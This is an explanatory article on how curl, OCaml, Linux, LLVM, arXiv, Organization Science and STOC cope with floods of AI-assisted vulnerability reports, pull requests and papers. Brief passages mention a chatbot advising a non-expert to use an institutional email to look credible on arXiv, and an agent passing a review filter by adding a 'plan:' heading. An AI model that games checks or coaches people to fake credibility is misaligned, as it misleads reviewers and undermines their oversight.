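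A maintainer first labels a new report as awaiting assessment, and anyone may comment on it. The team then rates the severity as none, low or medium, and reconsiders if someone makes a convincing objection. curl still waits for the release before it sends the details to the CVE catalogue, so most users' security software won't raise an alarm until there is a version to upgrade to.

Attackers can also read the reports and may have several weeks to use them, which Stenberg considers unfortunate but unavoidable. The added risk is probably modest, because curl previously also put fixes for minor flaws into its public code before a release. Before the new labels, however, curl did not identify these as security fixes, so attackers had to guess which of hundreds of changes mattered.

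Stenberg decided against dismissing every low-severity report, though that would have been a simpler way to reduce the load. His reasons were that reporters can appeal and that, if curl refused to assign a number to a real vulnerability, someone else would. The team can still refuse far-fetched cases, as it did with the dotted address, and has begun to do so more often.

There is little sign yet that outsiders are taking on much of the work. In his account of the first large batch under the new rule, Stenberg credits curl's own maintainers with the assessments and ends by asking for help. Three weeks is a short trial, though, and outsiders need time to learn enough about curl to be useful.

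### Two open pull requests per person

In the autumn, the surge in submissions, which had previously been limited to vulnerability reports, spread to pull requests written at least partly with AI. Their quality varied, and some contributors pasted in long machine-written explanations instead of answering questions themselves. In *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, Stenberg suspected that some did so because they didn't understand the code their agent had produced.

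curl responded by lowering its submission cap to two open pull requests per contributor, whether or not they use AI. The idea is that people should finish one change properly before they start on more. This is much milder than Pi's rule of automatically closing pull requests from strangers, and a newcomer with one good fix won't notice it.

The cap makes sense for a project where people decide on every merge. curl uses AI reviewers too, and Stenberg finds they often spot another problem or two in a complicated change after the human reviewers have no more objections. But he considers human reviews much better overall, because they also keep changes in line with curl's design.

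Stenberg has not published figures on the cap's effect. The cap limits how many pull requests each person can have waiting, but not how many people can submit them. It should work well if a few prolific users of agents are responsible for most of the increase, but it would hardly affect a large number of newcomers with one or two pull requests each. Of the 43 people who wrote code for curl's September release, 29 were new.

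### Forty-five claims from one scanner

In late October, curl joined a free service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. The first results arrived on 5 November in a single email that listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team set aside.

Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what happened next. He turned the files into separate GitHub issues, partly by hand, and spread them over several days to spare his colleagues. Less than two weeks after the email, the maintainers had reached a first verdict on all 45:

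| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 claims in this batch, 41 (91%) pointed to something worth fixing, although the confirmation rate, the share confirmed as vulnerabilities, was below average. Only about 58% of vulnerability reports earlier in 2026 had been useful in this sense, with about 43% describing ordinary bugs and roughly 15% real vulnerabilities. The confirmation rate was a fair measure of quality when unconfirmed reports were usually nonsense, but it works poorly when they describe real bugs.

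The confirmation rate also depends on what the team counts as a vulnerability, and curl had recently raised its bar for low severity. If the maintainers had counted two of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities, the rate would have been 15.6%, about the same as usual. Stenberg concludes that the reports were good but classified far too many issues as vulnerabilities. Similarly, an earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the team accepted one.

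The most worrying of the 45 claims is the one that was completely wrong. The scanner had the problem backwards, and a maintainer who trusted the other 44 reports and merged its proposed patch without reading it would have introduced the vulnerability the report described.

Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. When Stenberg published his account on 18 November, 11 of the 41 problems were still open. Most were theoretical, in that no user had ever complained about them. He wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

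### Filtering before sending

Anthropic could have spared curl most of this work by sending fewer reports, but it is not obvious which ones it should have held back. If it had sent only the one it rated above low severity, curl would have received one correct report but missed the other four vulnerabilities and all 36 bugs. Whether that would have been better depends on how much a minor flaw matters compared with an hour of a maintainer's time. The two sides value these differently because Anthropic can rerun its scanner whenever it likes, while curl cannot easily find another experienced maintainer.

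Other senders filter their findings much more strictly. Microsoft and GitHub cut 9,791 findings to 99 reports, or about 1%. If each finding took half an hour to check, maintainers would have needed about 4,900 hours for the full list and about 50 for the reports. However, a sender's filter can also discard real flaws, and the number of reports doesn't show how many were among the 9,692 findings dropped.

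In his talk, Stenberg quoted an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including the cost of any fixes. The ratio would be even higher at curl, where assessing one report takes hours or days.

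A sender that has to pay for this sorting has a reason to improve its tool that it lacks when volunteers do it for free. Senders can also save maintainers' time without withholding anything. Stenberg asks reporters to begin with a short paragraph, in their own words, describing the problem and the harm it could do. He thinks someone who cannot write this paragraph doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it. He also asks people with several findings to check first how the project would like to receive them.

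### More flaws found than fixed

People are also finding flaws in other software faster than maintainers can fix them. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which shows that large technology companies and open-source projects now report about 600 serious vulnerabilities in a typical month, up from a couple of dozen a few years ago. The article also covers newly found flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the process of fixing them slow and manual, and doubted it could cope with the number of flaws still to come.

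In November, OpenAI reported that its security model had found 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system (Fernholz, *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*). The company also used the model to prepare patches. If each issue took two hours to assess, which would be quick by curl's standards, one person would need about a year to assess them all. The kernel has many maintainers who could share this work, but they have other work to do.

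Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models shows many more reported than fixed. Some of the reports are recent, and if other projects judge them as curl did, many describe minor bugs that can safely wait, so the gap doesn't prove that maintainers are neglecting dangerous flaws. curl dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems the scanner found within two weeks, but it has several experienced maintainers, some of whom work on it full time. A project maintained by one volunteer in the evenings could take months to work through the same list, and attackers can run the same tools on its code in the meantime.

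### Should curl ignore the reports?

Opponents of AI often tell Stenberg to ignore the "slop". In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replies that the word no longer fits. He says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that a vulnerability is just as dangerous to users if an AI tool found it. No law obliges curl to fix its flaws, but the project has a reputation to protect, and some of its developers sell support contracts that promise secure releases.

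He also points out that every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI in some way. Ignoring such reports would therefore have kept curl closed to security reports permanently, and would have excluded Tong's September report of a high-severity flaw.

Ignoring security reports permanently would be riskier than ignoring them for a month, as curl did in July with no known harm. People who found flaws in July knew they could report them in August. If curl never reopened its inbox, they would have to publish the flaws, sell them or keep quiet, and none of these gets the code fixed before attackers learn of the problem.

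The argument for ignoring reports is much stronger when it is based on how trivial they are. Most of the November reports described faults that no user had ever encountered, and the team has already moved toward ignoring such reports by raising its bar for low severity. The risk is that the team becomes so used to reports that it dismisses serious ones, which outsiders cannot easily distinguish from a sensible change in standards. Handling reports publicly offers some protection, because anyone who thinks the team has dismissed a real vulnerability can read the report and object.

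## Open-source rules for machine-written contributions

In November 2025, developer Joel Reymont sent the open-source programming language OCaml a pull request of more than 13,000 lines, none of which Reymont had written. It added support for DWARF, a format that lets a debugger match machine code to the source lines and variables it came from. In *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, a thread on OCaml's forum, Reymont describes steering Anthropic's Claude Code for several days while OpenAI's Codex checked its work and then wrote roughly the last tenth. Reymont reported that all the tests passed and offered to deal with any problems.

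Gabriel Scherer, one of OCaml's maintainers, rejected the pull request. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, he objected that nobody had discussed the design beforehand, that the project had too few reviewers for such a long change, and that someone would have to maintain the code afterwards. The developers of OxCaml, a variant of OCaml, were already working on the same feature. The generated files also raised a copyright problem because they named an OxCaml contributor as an author. stein (2025) quotes Reymont's explanation: "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it."

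A more careful agent might have got the authorship right, but most of Scherer's other objections would apply even if every line of code were correct. Reymont had found that several projects wanted discussion and agreement before they saw any code. Reymont considered this incompatible with the most efficient way of using AI and started building a new compiler instead.

OCaml had no clear policy on AI-assisted code at the time. It has since adopted one, which a maintainer quotes in *Rejecting AI-generated code*, a forum thread that JF started. The policy rules out "low-effort productions of code that contributors do not understand", as well as plagiarism and invented security reports.

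### What projects allow

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. The count suggests that most popular projects have no written AI policy, and that most of those with one allow AI on conditions. It does not support the claim in Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted such contributions.

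The conditions vary by project, as these four examples show. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, sets out the kernel's rules. LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, has one of the most detailed policies. Web browser developers share a set of tests called web-platform-tests, which has a *Policy for LLM (AI) Use*. RedMonk, an analyst firm, and CodeNote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* describe the changing rules of Ghostty, a terminal program.

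| Project | AI-written code | Disclosure | If contributors break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed if a person reviews it and takes full responsibility | Requested, but no longer through a special tag | Maintainers may ignore unverified bug reports |
| LLVM | Allowed if the contributor has read it and can answer questions about it | Required for substantial AI-generated content | A maintainer requests changes, and moderators can lock the discussion |
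| web-platform-tests | Allowed | Encouraged for code, required for text in discussions | The project may ban repeat offenders |
| Ghostty | Allowed for accepted issues and for maintainers | Any AI assistance, under the original rule of August 2025 | The project may permanently block people who submit unverified AI output |

### Bans

The NetBSD operating system has refused AI-written code since 2024, and System76 bans AI content from its COSMIC desktop, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). The same article says NetBSD raised $120,000 in donations against a goal of $50,000. The ban evidently didn't deter donors, though they may have given for other reasons.

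In principle, a ban saves reviewers the most work because they don't have to assess AI-written code, but they first have to recognise it. OpenJDK, which develops the open-source version of Java, concedes in its policy that reliably telling AI-written content from human work is impossible. It still makes reviewers responsible for notifying a contributor when they see evidence of AI. The suggested clues include emoji, unnecessary comments and anything "uncannily cheerful or meticulous", so a careful newcomer could easily fall under suspicion. Contributors who want to evade the ban can easily delete clues such as emoji.

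In the OCaml thread, the maintainer who quotes this advice found it painful to contemplate. This maintainer also teaches, and has seen well-meaning students ignore a ban on AI because it makes no more sense to them than a ban on automatic indentation. Another participant replied that projects forbid plagiarism without investigating every contribution, and that a ban on AI could work the same way, by stating what the project wants. That is a reasonable defence for projects that object to AI on ethical or legal grounds. But such a ban reduces reviewers' workload only if people comply voluntarily, and the people who send the worst code are probably the least likely to do so.

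### Why Linux dropped its disclosure tag

Disclosure rules also depend on honesty. In early 2026, the Linux kernel began requiring contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to any patch, or proposed change, written with AI. Before the rule, Sasha Levin, an experienced maintainer, had submitted a patch without disclosing that a language model had written all of it. SoylentNews, reposting an article from Tom's Hardware, reports that the patch passed review and testing but made the kernel slower. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, admitted that reviewers had not examined it properly, partly because it had no AI label.

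The tag did not work well. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried it, or about 10%. One maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. Some had never read the rule, while others did not disclose their AI use because they feared a backlash. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, mentions a maintainer who removed the tags before applying patches. Reviewers could therefore learn almost nothing from a missing tag, since the author might not have used AI, might have forgotten the rule or might have been hiding something.

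In October, the kernel's leading maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and Levin wrote the patch that removed it. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that people can learn from a policy what the project expects, even if some of them cheat. Torvalds replied that contributors should be expected to understand their code and that it should not matter which tools they use. The dispute is partly about wording, because a separate document also asks contributors to disclose the use of code-generating tools, as a developer pointed out in a July message to the kernel's mailing list. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* says that document will stay as it is.

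Even perfect disclosure might not help reviewers much. An AI label made no detectable difference to Microsoft engineers' reviews in Butler and colleagues' experiment. Volunteers reviewing strangers' work may react more strongly to a label, but that would give contributors more reason to hide their use of AI. Disclosure hurts honest newcomers the most if reviewers put labelled work at the back of the queue, as 13.4% of respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* said they do with AI-written pull requests.

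### A person who answers for the code

The kernel's main safeguard is now the human submitter. Every patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies that they have the right to contribute the code, and AI agents may not add one. People who use an AI assistant to find and fix bugs must have the assistant try to trigger any non-trivial bug and check that the fix works. They must state in the report anything the assistant could not test.

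*AI usage* (2026), the policy of the code-timing library Google Benchmark, similarly requires contributors to understand both the problem and the solution and to be able to argue about them. "AI said so" does not count as an argument. But reviewers usually can't tell whether a contributor understands the code until they start reviewing it, and contributors can paste the reviewers' questions into a model and send back its answers. Such a rule makes someone responsible for the code but does little to limit the volume. Reymont had also claimed to understand the code and accepted responsibility for it, but OCaml still had nobody to review 13,000 lines.

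LLVM requires that a contribution be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review, and calls contributions that fail this test "extractive". A maintainer who suspects that a contribution is extractive can paste in a standard reply asking the contributor to justify the change, which leaves the next piece of work to the contributor. LLVM admits that nobody can weigh value against reviewing time objectively, and leaves the decision to the maintainers. They need this freedom to refuse correct but unwanted code, but it means a newcomer cannot know in advance what they will decide.

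LLVM also forbids agents from posting anything without human approval, except for one bot that maintains some of its build files. And it forbids using AI on "good first issues", the simple tasks it sets aside for beginners. These tasks are seldom urgent. LLVM offers them so that people can learn the codebase, which they won't do if an agent does the work.

### Size limits and trusted contributors

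None of the four projects in the table sets a maximum length as part of these rules. Maintainers could easily enforce a limit without guessing whether AI wrote the code, but contributors could easily evade it by splitting their work. With a limit of 500 lines, Reymont could have sent 26 pull requests, and the reviewers would have had just as much to read. Splitting helps if the pieces make sense separately, because maintainers can then reject the idea after reading the first one. A submission cap like curl's would at least have kept all 26 from arriving at once.

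Other projects screen contributors instead of code. Ghostty first required disclosure, then in January 2026 restricted outsiders' AI-written code to issues that its maintainers had already accepted. According to the note accompanying the change, bad pull requests had increased about tenfold. Since February, first-time contributors have had to ask for someone to vouch for them, "in your own words, not written by AI", and the project automatically closes pull requests from anyone who has not been vouched for. tldraw, a whiteboard tool, closes all pull requests from outsiders.

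Vouching saves maintainers a lot of reading because they only have to assess a short request before deciding whether to let someone contribute. But an agent can write that request, and an approved contributor can later submit code they have not read. Ghostty's rule could also be hard on people who write poor English, whereas LLVM lets them use AI for translation and copy-editing. Closing all outside contributions is much harder to evade, but the project then has to find future maintainers some other way.

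In a study that *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites, casual contributors were 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits. A project that shuts them out loses little code in the short term, but it is harder to tell which of them would have kept contributing.

### What reviewers lose when they teach an agent

LLVM used to review almost anything that strangers sent, because submitting a change was a sign that someone might become a long-term contributor. In *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, an LLVM developer describes a newcomer's AI-written pull request that drew more than 100 comments. The newcomer had elsewhere called the code terrible, but the pull request did not mention AI, and LLVM did not require disclosure at the time. The developer argues that LLVM will exhaust its reviewers unless it rejects either newcomers or AI-written code,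 and prefers to reject the code.

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, debated AI contributions in early 2026 without reaching a decision. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports Simon Richter's concern that an agent can do a junior developer's tasks under guidance but learns nothing from it, so the project gets no lasting benefit from the time its members spend guiding the agent. Torvalds went further at the October meeting, saying it was time to make contributing to the kernel harder for newcomers. Nearly 800 people had made their first kernel contribution in the latest development cycle.

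Newcomers' pull requests already seem less likely to be merged. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. The figure does not show whether maintainers became stricter, submissions became worse, or both.

### Predicting which changes will take the most effort

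Sorting pull requests before anyone reads them could save time without excluding any contributors in advance. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) developed a model for this in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, using 33,707 pull requests by agents. The model ranks pull requests by how much review effort they are likely to require, using information available on submission, such as the number of changed lines, the file types and the length of the description. They measured effort by counting reviews and comments, and defined the top 20% as high-effort.

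With a "review budget" of 20%, maintainers look at the fifth of pull requests that the model ranks highest. These contained 69% of the high-effort ones. If 1,000 pull requests arrive and 200 are high-effort, the model's top 200 would include 138 of the high-effort ones and miss 62. A random selection of 200 would include about 40. The budget counts pull requests rather than working hours, so reviewing the selected fifth would take far more than a fifth of the reviewers' time.

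Much of the model's success comes from measuring length. Given a random high-effort pull request and another random one, the model ranks the high-effort one higher 96% of the time, while ranking by length alone does so 93% of the time. In repositories the model had not seen in training, these figures fell to 83% and 65%, respectively. A project that installed the model would also be new to it, so the project cannot count on finding 69%.

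Dao and colleagues suggest using such predictions to quickly reject low-quality contributions that take a lot of effort to review. But their measure of effort indicates little about quality. A valuable feature may attract a long discussion, while a bad change that someone approves without comment counts as almost no effort. They also don't report how many of the selected pull requests the projects would have wanted. Projects merged 28.3% of pull requests within a minute, and maintainers accepted 68.7% of the rest. Agents abandoned only 3.8% of the pull requests on which people had given feedback, which is a weak basis for rejecting work unread.

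Dao and colleagues also propose immediately rejecting complex pull requests that have no plan. Their software recognises a plan by words such as "plan:" or "steps:", so an agent could pass by adding a heading, while a person who made a sound change without knowing about the rule would fail. They acknowledge that a filter based on size could penalise large but necessary restructuring, and suggest exceptions for pull requests linked to an issue.

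*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, an October 2026 study, surveyed 239 people with code review experience and found that they use different criteria. Before reviewing AI-written pull requests, 66.5% wanted the automatic tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. About half (51%) put off very large pull requests that the author had not divided into clear parts, so size matters to many of them, as it does in the model. But more (64.9%) put off pull requests with vague descriptions, which the author can fix in a few minutes.

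Most respondents favoured some special handling, but not automatic closure, when they suspected that a newcomer had sent AI-written code without intending to stay. They gave more weight to what newcomers did during the review, such as responding to failed tests and feedback, than to a newcomer's reputation. Dao and colleagues' model cannot use this behaviour because it makes its prediction before the review. If the project closes the pull request at that point, a newcomer who would have responded well never gets the chance.

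These are stated preferences, and respondents may be less patient in practice. They were also stricter about AI-written code. If the tests passed, 52.3% would probably accept a person's restructuring of existing code without asking for more explanation, but only 19.7% would do the same for an AI-written one. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than this gap, because the question about AI always came second and was worded differently.

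Using the ranking to assign reviewers would be fairer than using it to decide which pull requests get reviewed at all. An experienced maintainer could look briefly at the pull requests likely to take the most effort, ask for a smaller first step where that makes sense, and leave the simple ones to others. If a project wants to close the highest-ranked pull requests automatically, it could still review a random sample of them and count how many it would have merged.

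## Research papers at arXiv, journals and conferences

Many researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science first publish on arXiv, a free online repository of preprints, or papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed. The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded it in 1991. Before a paper goes online, volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the subject check that it is in the right category, meets basic scholarly standards and would interest other researchers. They don't referee papers or send authors comments, so readers have to find the errors themselves.

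*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of a new limit on submissions, gives the September totals for 2016, 2024 and 2026. The 2025 total comes from RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*. The figure for October 2026, the first month under the limit, comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

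| Month | Submissions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | 329 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 686 |
| September 2025 | 26,646 | 888 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 1,345 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | 1,360 |

Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double and then almost doubled again in two. Growth also sped up during 2026. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado* reports 270,685 submissions from January to September, 30% more than in the same months of 2025, and a 51% increase for September alone.

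### When one look was enough

Ginsparg told Singh (2025) that a moderator used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day and could usually tell at a glance whether the author knew the field. He calls this "career review". Moderators had nothing against new ideas, but a paper announcing that Einstein was wrong would fail because its author showed no sign of knowing why that was improbable.

Language models let anyone imitate the signs that moderators looked for. Ginsparg's son asked one how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it generated a complete paper, with figures and references but no technical content, and a recommendation to use arXiv. When he asked whether a lack of expertise would be a problem, its answer was to register with an institutional email address, which arXiv treated at the time as a sign of credibility. Ginsparg finds that the abstracts and even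 single paragraphs of such papers can look reasonable, and that readers notice the gaps only when they try to follow the argument.

Other papers are still easy to reject, though someone has to open them first. The late astronomer Ralph Wijers, who was one of arXiv's editorial leaders, gave the example of a four-page paper with fifty subsections, some of them empty, according to Xataka.

According to Xataka, arXiv has between 150 and 300 moderators. If they shared September's papers equally, each would get between four and nine a day. That is fewer than the ten to fifteen abstracts a moderator used to skim, so arXiv could probably still give every paper one look. But it doesn't have enough moderators to read each one carefully, as fluent but empty papers require. The work is also unevenly spread. The Insider reports that submissions to arXiv's section on artificial intelligence grew more than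 sixfold in two years. September's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, roughly one for every four or five submissions.

### Suspending careless authors

arXiv first tightened its entry rules. At the end of October 2025, its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Gault (2026) reports that in January 2026 arXiv also stopped treating an academic email address as sufficient qualification, and began requiring new authors to find an established author to endorse them. Ginsparg had traced the rise in rejections mainly to newcomers, so the endorsement rule targeted the right group. Submissions kept growing anyway. Perhaps endorsements were easy to get, or perhaps established authors had started writing more as well.

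In May 2026, arXiv announced that it would suspend authors for a year if a paper contained clear evidence that they had not checked a language model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, explained that in such a case "we can't trust anything in the paper," 404 Media reported. His examples of such evidence include references to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction from the model to replace the made-up numbers in a table with real ones.

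CERN Courier (2026) explains how arXiv's suspensions work. A detection program flags suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses. After a year the author can ask to return, but in some cases arXiv will accept their next few papers, typically three, only if they have already passed peer review. Co-authors share the blame if they agreed to be named on the paper. When someone in a collaboration of thousands uploads a paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main penalty to the collaboration.

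arXiv's demand for clear evidence protects honest authors, since few people could innocently leave a chatbot's instructions in their results. It also means the rule catches little besides carelessness. An author can have an agent confirm that every reference exists without improving the paper's argument. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that there are many possible detection tools. Testing and installing them is difficult to keep up with because each is useful only briefly, as models improve and users adapt.

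### Two submissions a month

Since 1 October 2026, a person may submit no more than two new papers to arXiv per calendar month, across all subjects, and have no more than three in moderation at once. The limit of three dates from 2024. The Insider gives the finer terms:

- A rejected paper counts towards the two, because moderators have already spent time on it.
- A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it.
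- A paper removed before publication does not count.
- A paper still in moderation from the month before does not use up any of the new month's allowance.

Revised versions of existing papers have a separate limit, of one a week after the fifth version.

Until October, moderators decided for themselves when to restrict a submitter. Boboris explains that there used to be an obvious practical limit to how fast one person could write papers, and moderators stepped in when someone far exceeded it. With AI tools, nobody is sure where that limit lies. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap to give arXiv time to improve its moderation and work out a reasonable submission rate.

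The other reason is fairness. A relatively small share of authors submits many poor papers, according to a statement by Dietterich that Gault quotes, and this can delay good papers by days or weeks. arXiv also reports increases in narrow papers, dense AI-written papers, and "salami" papers, in which researchers split one study into several publications.

The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the cap by having different co-authors upload their papers. A small group that wanted to flood the site could do the same, since ten people who list each other as authors can submit twenty papers a month. Prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were explanations for their output, but the cap applies equally to them and to people who submit rubbish. Rejected papers also count towards the cap, so an author whose paper is rejected by mistake loses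 half of that month's allowance.

October's total was still a record. The daily average rose by only 1%, compared with about 3.5% a month over the previous year, so the cap may have slowed growth a little, though one month is weak evidence either way. Because each person could submit at most two papers, at least 21,000 people must have uploaded one in October. Either prolific authors have spread their work over their co-authors' accounts, or most of the growth comes from people who submit only one or two papers a month. Like curl's limit on open pull requests, the cap does little about large numbers of occasional contributors.

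The cap could still help moderators without reducing total submissions. Dietterich complained about the time that certain authors take up, and if their papers take the longest to review, replacing some of those papers with ordinary ones would reduce the work. Waiting times and support tickets would therefore be a better test of the policy than the number of submissions.

SocArXiv, a smaller repository for the social sciences, restricted a topic instead. Its director, Philip N. Cohen (2026), writes that for about three months from November 2025 it turned away papers about AI models and theories of AI's future, with case-by-case exceptions for some empirical research on AI in society. The pause was meant to reduce moderators' workload, send AI-oriented authors elsewhere and allow time to draft a policy. A moderator can apply such a rule in seconds without judging quality or guessing who wrote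 the text. But it excludes careful research on AI and does nothing about machine-written papers on other subjects.

### What one journal found in its files

Journals read submissions more closely than arXiv does, and they keep records of what they reject. *More Versus Better* (2026), written by the editors of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, covers all 6,957 initial submissions and 10,389 written reviews that the journal handled from January 2021 to February 2026. Because these records include rejected manuscripts, researchers can use them to separate what authors write from what editors select, which they can't do with published papers alone. The submissions came from 11,887 authors, and submission volume has risen 42% since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*.

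The editors ran every text through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text is AI-written. Shy Cohen reports in *AI is flooding peer review* that the number of manuscripts with little or no detectable AI writing fell. By February 2026, most submissions showed at least some, and the fastest-growing group scored above 70%.

Readability fell as well. One of the editors' measures was Flesch Reading Ease, a standard formula in which a higher score means easier text:

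Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where lower scores mean harder text. At 1.9 syllables per word, it scores about 26. The writing in submissions was 1.28 standard deviations worse in January 2026 than in January 2021. If that refers to the spread between individual papers, and the spread follows a bell curve, an average paper from 2026 would have ranked around the bottom 10% for writing in 2021.

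Papers with higher AI scores tended to score lower on readability, with a moderate correlation of −0.4. The readability formula only counts words and syllables, so simple nonsense would score well. AI-heavy manuscripts also contained more jargon and abstract nouns, but they hedged less, used the passive voice less and were more specific, so the prose was not worse in every way.

After ChatGPT's release, editors invited authors to revise and resubmit 11.9% of papers with an AI score below 15%, compared with 3.2% of those scoring 70% or more. Editors therefore go through about eight papers in the first group for each invitation, and about 31 in the second. The chance of an invitation fell most clearly above a score of about 30%.

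This doesn't prove that using AI made the papers worse, because authors with weak material or little time may rely on it most, and their papers would have done badly anyway. Some evidence suggests that incentives play a part. The University of Texas at Dallas ranks business schools by counting their papers in 24 journals, and the schools that had responded most strongly to the ranking also increased their submissions after ChatGPT appeared. The increase was concentrated in papers with AI scores above 15%. The editors conclude that AI amplifies an existing pressure to produce many papers. That seems right, but it is hard to say how much of the increase this pressure explains.

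### How far to trust the detector

All of these comparisons depend on Pangram. The editors stress that no detector is reliable enough to judge a single text, and they draw conclusions only about large groups. Reviews written before ChatGPT's release serve as a check. Pangram detected AI use in almost none of them, so it evidently doesn't often mistake human reviews for machine-written ones.

There is no such check for AI text that Pangram misses. Much of the AI writing in the sample probably came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose habits were easy to recognise. A manuscript written by a newer model, or edited well by its author, could end up in the lowest group. The comparison would then be between clumsy use of AI and everything else, including skilful use. This comparison is good evidence about the manuscripts burdening the editors, but weak evidence that AI cannot help anyone write a decent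 paper. The editors used AI for coding, outlining and phrasing in their own article, which scored 8.8%.

### More editors

Editorial screening still worked at *Organization Science*, where published articles remain overwhelmingly human-written, judging by their abstracts. In their own summary, the journal's AI Task Force report *More Versus Better, Part III*, the editors say they reject most AI-written papers without sending them out for review.

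*Organization Science* kept this up by recruiting, going from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. Since submissions rose by 42%, the average senior editor should have almost 30% fewer papers, although some deputy editors now handle more than 250 a year. The machine-learning conference ICLR, by contrast, let the number of submissions per area chair rise. But most people who do this work at a journal are academics who aren't paid for it, and *Organization Science* can't double its editors every few years. Many of its recruits presumably also review for other journals.

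### Results that nobody has understood

In mathematics, many of the new machine-written papers are correct. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on open problems in mathematics and mathematical physics, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. The manuscripts contain 372 groups of results, and OpenAI withdrew three of them because of errors. A spokesperson said nearly every result came from giving one agent a single instruction, though some needed several attempts. Under arXiv's cap, one person would need thirty years to submit all 722 manuscripts.

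Computers have checked whether some of these proofs are correct, but the checks don't explain why a theorem is true or what else the method could prove. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told RMF24 that going through all the new papers every day has become impossible without AI tools to pick out the best ones. He complains that the provisional papers explain things badly. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that publishing discoveries in bulk without context could harm the field. A new website, Hexagon, collects such papers as "pre-preprints" until people have verified and understood them.

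STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make authors understand their papers before they submit them. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, an author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

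STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the roughly 800 that each of the two previous editions drew. The rules didn't keep submissions at their old level, but there might have been many more without them, given how much AI contributed to mathematics in 2026. Because STOC introduced all the rules together, it is impossible to tell from the total what effect any one of them had.

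### How an explanation differs from a cap

A cap limits how many papers one person can send to reviewers, whatever their quality, so someone with five bad papers can submit them all while someone with eight good ones has to hold some back. Its advantage is that a computer can enforce it without anyone having to judge the papers.

Requiring a video explanation adds work for each paper. Suppose an author who knows the proof needs only two hours to record the video, while an author who let an agent write the paper would first have to study it for two weeks or give up on submitting it. The requirement then restores some of the difference in effort that used to make a well-written paper a sign of a serious author.

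The two rules also stop different people. Someone who understands twenty AI-assisted results could explain them all, but the cap would let them submit only five. A student who asked an agent to solve one famous problem and got a correct proof they can't follow would be well within the cap but should struggle with the video.

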